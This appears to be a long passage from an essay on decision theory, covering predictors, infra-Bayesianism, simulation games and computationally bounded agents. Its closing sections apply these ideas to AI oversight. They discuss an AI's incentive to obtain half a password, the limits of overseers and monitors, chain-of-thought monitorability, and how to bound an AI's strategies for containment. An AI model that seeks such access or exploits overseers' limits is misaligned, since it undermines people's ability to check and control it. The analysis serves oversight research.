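Several strategies can be ratifiable at once. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent that uses the same strategy, and each earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, although the last earns only 2/3 on average.

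If transitions and rewards are continuous in the strategy, at least one strongly ratifiable strategy exists, but a learner may never converge to one. In Death in Damascus, the strongly ratifiable strategy is to choose between the cities by tossing a fair coin. A common type of learner, which takes the action that looks best but occasionally experiments, cannot converge to this strategy because it always strongly favours one city. Learners that change their probabilities more smoothly often do converge, but Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which even these learners almost surely never converge.

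### A predictor built from ordinary environments

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, represents a predictor without making the strategy an input to the environment. A hypothesis can be a set of environments with no probabilities assigned to them, and the agent evaluates each strategy by the environment in which it does worst. To model a predictor, *Belief functions and decision theory* uses one environment for each possible prediction. Each has its prediction built in and responds only to what the agent actually does.

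This is not enough by itself. In Newcomb's problem, the worst environment for either choice is the one with an empty box, where one-boxing yields nothing and two-boxing yields $1,000. The theory therefore adds a rule that if the agent's action contradicts the built-in prediction, the history ends in "Nirvana", which counts as infinite reward:

| | Environment predicts one-boxing | Environment predicts two-boxing | Worst case |
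|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent one-boxes** | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| **Agent two-boxes** | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worst case is now always the environment with the correct prediction, so the agent one-boxes. It never receives the infinite reward, which only serves to exclude wrong predictions from the worst case. The adversary's choice of environment, rather than the environment itself, now depends on the agent's strategy. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces the infinite reward with a logical contradiction, which counts as the lowest possible loss.

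The method also handles counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it expected the agent to pay on heads. Paying is worth (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950 on average. An environment that wrongly predicts a refusal has a 50% chance of being contradicted, so the agent can rule it out and choose to pay. According to *Infra-Bayesianism distillation*, the theory differs here from evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the rest of the world. The two theories agree in Newcomb's problem, but an evidential agent that has already seen heads keeps its $100.

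Infra-Bayesianism also differs from evidential theory in a blackmail problem. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner $1 million. A predictor who knows whether there are termites writes to the owner only if there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is good evidence that the house is sound. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, because a policy of paying costs 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while a policy of refusing costs $10,000.

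### Predictions that nobody can prove wrong

The method fails if a wrong prediction can prevent the agent from ever contradicting it. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor puts in the million only if the agent would one-box on seeing it. An agent that would do so, but takes both boxes if the million is missing, should earn $1 million. Now consider the environment that predicts two-boxing in either case. It leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted. The agent never sees the full box, so it can't show that the prediction for that case was wrong. Its worst case is therefore $1,000, no better than if it always took both.

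The theory calls the missing condition pseudocausality. Roughly, it requires every misprediction that would lower the agent's reward to have some chance of putting the agent where its action would contradict the prediction. A predictor that occasionally fills the box by mistake meets this condition. Any positive chance is enough if contradictions earn infinite reward, but with a bounded reward the agent may need to face the problem many times. If the predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time, a wrong prediction has a 37% chance of going 100 rounds without being contradicted. For a perfect predictor, *Belief functions and decision theory* instead gives the contradiction an infinitely small but nonzero probability, and treats that as enough to exclude an environment from the worst case.

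The same work allows a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will one-box for the next 100 rounds, but not a predictor that fills it only if the agent will one-box forever. If the prediction covered all future rounds, a change of strategy arbitrarily far in the future would greatly affect the reward now, and the proof that a best strategy exists would fail. The theory also covers only deterministic strategies. A prediction that the agent will one-box with probability 1/2 would be harder to handle, since no single action contradicts it.

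### A first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind, for problems in which the state never changes. In their Newcomb test, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent box holds $1. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's average reward is

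10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p),

which rises with p if α is above 0.55 and falls if α is below it. The agent chose the best strategy on both sides of this threshold. With the standard payoffs, the threshold would be 0.5005.

This test does not show that the Nirvana device works in practice, because the program passes the agent's strategy directly to the environment. The agent also knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn, and any program that maximised the same formula would make the same choices.

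Another experiment involves learning but no predictor. One of two options gives a reward more often, but in "risky" worlds it occasionally loses 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that began by assuming only 1% were risky had a median regret of about 610, compared with 9.6 for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent that began with the correct figure. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raised its median regret to 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that began with the correct figure. Worst-case evaluation helped only when the Bayesian agent's initial assumption was badly wrong.

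### Prediction by simulation

A predictor could also run a copy of the agent and see what it does. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing agents in many environments that do this, to measure how well the agents take their own behaviour into account.

If the agent cannot tell whether it is the predictor's simulated copy, the simulated and real choices belong in one information set, as with the absent-minded driver's two exits. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that even causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, might then recommend one-boxing, because a copy that one-boxes causes the predictor to fill the real box. If the agent cares about the real payoff and thinks it is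 the copy with probability x, one-boxing gains $1,000,000x and gives up $1,000(1 − x), so it is the better choice if x is above 1/1,001.

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study two agents that watch a simulation of themselves before they act. Suppose each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator earns 0. A single simulation does not lead them to cooperate, because agents who have watched it know that they are real and can no longer influence each other, so they defect regardless of what they saw.

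In the recursive version, the simulated agents also watch a simulation before acting, and so on, but each attempt to start another simulation fails with probability 1%. The innermost pair acts first and sees nothing. Every other pair sees everything that happened in the simulations nested inside its own world, and the real pair acts last. Only the real pair's actions affect the payoffs.

If each simulation starts with probability p, the real pair sees exactly t earlier rounds with probability pᵗ(1 − p). This is also the weight of round t, counting from 0, in an infinitely repeated game with discount factor p. Kovarik and colleagues prove that every combination of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium, for example if both agents cooperate until they see a defection and defect from then on. With p = 0.99, an agent that has seen only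 cooperation is real with probability 1%. Its expected payoff is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02 if it defects and 2 if it cooperates.

Because of the equivalence, the less attractive equilibria of repeated games also carry over, including unfair ones and permanent defection. For example, if the agents know that there can be at most ten simulations, those who have seen ten know that they are real and defect. Those who have seen nine expect this and defect too, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so cooperation fails from the start.

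The agents may know how many simulations have run inside their own situation, but they must not be able to tell whether that situation is itself a simulation. Each information set therefore contains real and simulated decisions with the same visible history. No pair of agents acts twice after seeing the same number of rounds, so the disputes over what the absent-minded driver should believe mostly do not arise.

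It is easy to keep simple programs from telling whether they are being simulated. Suppose two donors each submit a program that reads a list of earlier donations and returns an amount, and a trusted third party runs the simulations and pays the final amounts. The programs receive only numbers, which can look the same in every round. If the programs had to pay through their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

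### Whether these are legitimate models

A perfect predictor can make a model incoherent. Suppose both boxes are transparent, the predictor fills one of them exactly when the agent will actually one-box, and the agent's rule is to two-box if that box is full and one-box if it is empty. Neither a full nor an empty box is consistent with both the agent's rule and the predictor's, so the model is not solvable in Witsenhausen's sense. The contradiction disappears if the predictor responds only to what the agent's rule prescribes for a full box. Kovarik and colleagues recommend studying simulated AI agents partly because the modeller then has to specify how the prediction works.

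Causal decision theorists instead object that a model in which one-boxing raises the chance of a full box treats a correlation as a causal effect. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the agent's acts. The million is already either in the box or not when the agent chooses, so a causal theorist takes "full" and "empty" as the states and gives each the same probability whichever act the agent considers. Two-boxing is then always better by $1,000.

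Evidential theorists think the correlation should affect the agent's choice. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, they value one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. *Egan and Agents* argues that this reasoning misleads the agent in Newcomb's problem and proposes keeping the evidential formula but using equal conditional probabilities for the two acts.

The two sides can agree on how to model a strategy that someone chooses before the prediction. A developer who publishes a program that one-boxes causes the predictor to fill the box, so a causal theorist can use a strategy-dependent model for the developer's decision. The same goes for a car maker choosing how its fleet will drive. The two sides disagree about a single car in a single encounter, after the other driver has decided what to expect.

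## Strategies that information permits but computation does not

A predictor that has an agent's source code and seed can work out the agent's next move only if it has time to run the program. Every decision maker faces a similar limit, but information sets and information fields leave it out. They allow every rule that treats indistinguishable situations alike, however hard the rule is to compute.

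### A bet on a prime factor

Suppose a screen shows the product of two large random primes. An agent earns 1 for naming the last digit of the smaller prime and 0 otherwise. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so a guess is right a quarter of the time. The last digit of the product doesn't help, because a product ending in 1, for example, can come from factors ending in 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 9 and 9.

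The standard model counts the winning rule as an available strategy, as it did with the number that encoded a coin toss, so it values the bet at 1. That is four times what the bet is worth to an agent that cannot factor the number. Putting all the numbers into one information set would also be wrong, because an agent that cannot factor a number can still copy it and send it to someone who can.

Which numbers an agent can factor depends on its hardware and software. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a public challenge to factor the kind of number that RSA encryption relies on being hard to factor. Stephen Weis factored it on 19 September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors, which show that the winning answer for this number is 9. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) had reported the previous record, an 862-bit number, on 3 September. According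 to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The number was already public, but the new software and hardware made another strategy feasible.

A 600-digit number, like the one in the earlier coin example, is still far too hard to factor. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, estimated on 1 December that a 2,048-bit number, which has 617 digits, would be about 35 billion times as hard to factor by the same method. Better methods can make such estimates outdated. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that AI agents had helped find a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit numbers.

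The difficulty also depends on when the agent chooses its program. Halpern and Pass (2011) point out in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* that if the agent may choose after seeing the input, there is always a trivial program that gives the right answer. For RSA-896 alone, the one-line program "say 9" wins immediately. A modeller can avoid this problem by making the agent choose one program for many possible numbers, or by representing its uncertainty about which program is right.

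### Restricting the class of strategies

The most direct repair is to choose a class Π of strategies and look for the best one in it:

V(Π) = max over π in Π of E[U(π)],

where U(π) is the utility that results from strategy π. Common classes include:

| Class | What defines a strategy |
|---|---|
| Memoryless strategies | The probability π(a \| o) of each action a, given the current observation o |
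| Finite-state controllers | The probability π(a \| m, o) of each action, given a memory state m, and a rule η(m, o) for the next memory state |
| A given network architecture | A setting θ of the network's parameters, which determines its output f_θ(o) |
| Bounded programs | Any program that stays within a limit on time or memory |

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) attributes the last approach, known as bounded optimality, to work by Russell and Subramanian in 1995.

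The rule that free information never hurts a single decision maker can fail when the agent is limited to a restricted class of strategies. Suppose an agent must guess the result of a fair coin flip and can store only its latest reading of the coin. If it receives one reading that is correct 90% of the time, it can guess correctly 90% of the time. If it then receives a second, free reading that is correct only 60% of the time, its success rate falls to 60%, because the second reading replaces the first. An agent that could choose its own memory rule would keep the first reading and still guess correctly 90% of the time.

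A restriction can also remove an equilibrium, as it did for forgetful Bob when he could use only independent random draws. Sometimes it leaves a player without a best reply. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2015) considers players who may use any program whose running time is polynomial in the length of its input. For every such program that tries to decrypt a message, there may be another that does slightly better by trying for slightly longer. The paper's definition of equilibrium therefore ignores gains that become negligible as the messages get longer.

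They also show when a modeller can safely merge information sets. In their example, one player seals a choice of two options in an envelope and the other has to guess it. The players can replace the envelope with a commitment scheme, an encrypted message that fixes the choice but hides it until the sender reveals a key. A player with unlimited computing power could read the choice from the message, so in the ordinary tree the two choices lead to different information sets. But the messages are computationally indistinguishable. For every fast test D,

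|P(D = 1, given the first choice) − P(D = 1, given the second)| ≤ ε(n),

where ε(n) shrinks faster than any power of 1/n as the message length n grows. Halpern and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the envelope game has a counterpart in the encrypted game. An analyst can therefore study the simpler game, but the result does not establish whether messages of a particular length are secure.

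### Charging for computation

A second repair allows every program but makes the agent pay for its use. In Halpern and Pass (2014), *Algorithmic Rationality*, each player chooses a program M to maximise

E[u(s, M(t), C(M, t))],

where s is the state, t is the program's input, M(t) is its output, and C(M, t) is its complexity, such as its running time or use of memory. In games with several players, u can also depend on the other players' outputs and complexities.

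*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) multiplies the payoff by (1 − δ)ᵗ, where t is now the number of computing steps and δ is smaller for a player with a faster computer. If the prize in the factoring bet halves with each day of computing, an immediate guess is worth 1/4 and factoring the number in ten days is worth 1/1,024, so the agent should guess. With a computer ten times as fast, factoring takes one day and is worth 1/2, so the agent should factor. A faster computer can thus change the agent's best strategy even when its information and preferences stay the same.

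A game can lose its equilibrium if randomising lowers a player's payoff even slightly. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and that a player whose program randomises has 0.1 deducted from its payoff. Before the deduction, a random mixture cannot earn more on average than the best move in it, so a player who randomises can always gain by switching to that move and avoiding the deduction. Neither player would therefore randomise in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them is not winning and can gain by switching to the move that beats the other's. The game therefore has no equilibrium, and the same argument works if the deduction is a millionth. However, if both players choose each move with equal probability, neither can gain more than the deduction by changing. Halpern and Pass also prove that an equilibrium exists if players choose among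 finitely many deterministic programs and can randomise between them with no deduction.

A penalty for computation can also create equilibria. Suppose two players meet for a known number of rounds. In each round they earn 3 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator −5. The usual backward reasoning implies that both always defect. But Halpern and Pass show that "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, can be an equilibrium if using memory carries a penalty. A player could gain 2 by defecting in the final round, but would need memory to count the rounds. If there are 50 rounds and each round's payoff is worth 10% less than the one before, that gain is worth only about 0.01, so a penalty of 0.02 for using memory sustains cooperation throughout. If the players could see a display of the rounds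 remaining, they could avoid the penalty, and this equilibrium would disappear.

Accounting for computation also changes the value of information. In an example from Halpern and Pass, a secret worth $1 million is in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. An agent with time to try 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of opening it, worth about $1. If the agent learns the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination and is certain to succeed. The standard calculation gives those digits no value, because they do not change the probabilities of what the secret might be. Someone analyzing an AI's incentives without accounting for computation could therefore conclude that the AI has no reason to obtain half a password.

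The difficulty with this repair is choosing the right penalties for computation. A modeller can justify almost any behaviour by penalising the alternatives heavily enough, as Halpern and Pass acknowledge. Their framework also assumes that players know the penalty for each program and can find the best program without being penalised for the search.

### Measuring usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure how much an observation X helps a given class 𝒱 of predictors to predict Y. A predictor f assigns probabilities to the values of Y, either from X or from no input, written ∅. The smallest average prediction errors that the class can achieve are

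H(Y | X) = min over f in 𝒱 of E[−log f[X](Y)] and

H(Y | ∅) = min over f in 𝒱 of E[−log f[∅](Y)].

The usable information is H(Y | ∅) − H(Y | X). With logarithms to base 2, its unit is the bit.

In the factoring bet, the answer is one of four equally likely digits, so H(Y | ∅) is 2 bits. The displayed number provides 2 bits of usable information to predictors that can factor it and almost none to predictors that cannot. If someone writes the factors beside the number, both kinds of predictor get 2 bits. Processing data can therefore add usable information, as decryption does. In standard information theory, which assumes unlimited computing power, processing data can never add information about another variable.

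Xu and colleagues impose a condition called optional ignorance, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If some predictor in a class makes a particular prediction after seeing an input, the class must also contain a predictor that makes the same prediction whatever the input is. The agent that always stored the latest reading could not ignore it, and a trained AI model may also be unable to ignore its input.

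Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, tested a fixed model on 400 images of the retina, some showing signs of the eye disease glaucoma. When they gave it the outputs of three image-analysis tools, 178 of its correct answers became wrong. Enough of its wrong answers became correct that balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for diseased and healthy eyes, fell only from 0.636 to 0.627. On chest X-rays, however, adding tool outputs raised balanced accuracy from 0.676 to 0.821.

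A separate instance of the same model then compared the outputs with the image and decided which ones to pass on. Balanced accuracy on the retina images rose to 0.730, compared with 0.637 when the same number of outputs were chosen at random. Passing on fewer outputs did not help by itself, so the improvement came from choosing better ones.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can be negative for a single case, so a positive average can hide cases in which information misleads a predictor. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to learning. It divides the information in data into the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract and the remainder, which still looks random to that learner. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom generator looks random unless the learner has the seed.

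Usable information is easier to estimate from data than the standard kind, but the modeller still has to choose the class of predictors. It also measures predictive accuracy rather than payoff, and a small improvement in prediction may make no difference or may determine the best choice, depending on the decision.

### Choosing limits for a trained AI

The class of all possible parameter settings for a network includes many strategies that training would never find, but leaves out what the system might do with more time or better tools. Claude did not have to factor RSA-896 within its own network, because it could adapt a program and run it on other machines. A realistic class of strategies for such a system has to account for its tools, computing budget and any help it can obtain.

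A successful test shows that an AI can carry out a strategy, but a failed test shows only that it did not do so with the instructions and resources it was given. Whether it is better to model the AI as having too many strategies or too few depends on the purpose of the analysis. Developers who want to contain an AI should include everything it has shown it can do, plus a margin for improvement. Developers who rely on an AI to catch another system's mistakes should include only what it has done reliably. When several parties respond to one another, it is safer to check the conclusion with both a small and a large class of strategies.

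The modeller can also calculate how capable the AI would have to be for the conclusion to change. Suppose the AI must choose between the factoring bet and a guaranteed 0.5 before seeing the number. If it can factor the number with probability r and otherwise guesses, the bet is worth r + (1 − r)/4, which exceeds 0.5 when r is above 1/3. The developers then need evidence only about whether r is above 1/3, and they should check again whenever the model, its tools or its computing budget improves.

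This kind of calculation can be too hard for the analyst as well. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) proves that computing the value of perfect information is NP-complete, even for a single decision maker with perfect recall.

### The overseer's limits

Models also need to represent limits on what human overseers can infer from their observations, as with the drone operator who could not interpret the laser data. In the File Deletion Game, the user and the AI could earn 2 if the user knew whether the code was legacy or modern, but only 7/4 if not. Showing the code to a user who cannot tell the difference leaves the payoff at 7/4, although it would be 2 in a standard model. The theorem about eliciting latent knowledge similarly idealises agents by assuming that they draw the best possible inferences from what they observe.

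Questioning an AI may not help its overseer either. Halpern and Pass describe someone who earns 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100. Asking an informant seven yes-or-no questions would identify the number and raise the expected payoff from 1 to 100. But if the informant will reveal the number only to someone who first factors a large product, the conversation is worth almost nothing to a person who cannot do so. An AI's answers can likewise be complete and accurate but of little use to an overseer who cannot do the computation needed to extract the information.

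Sometimes the AI can do the hard part and leave the overseer an easy check. If it claims that the answer to the factoring bet is 9, the overseer can ask for both factors, multiply them and use a fast test to confirm that they are prime. Written reasoning can help in a similar way. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that a monitor with limited abilities may get more usable information from a model's reasoning than from its output alone. But many claims have no known short proof that a person could check, such as the claim that a large program contains no hidden flaw.

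More material can also make oversight worse if the overseer cannot disregard the misleading parts. If reading takes effort, even a rational overseer will stop once the next page is unlikely to change the decision. A model of oversight should therefore include the time, training and software that the overseer has. If the overseer relies on another AI to interpret the evidence, the model also has to include that AI's mistakes.
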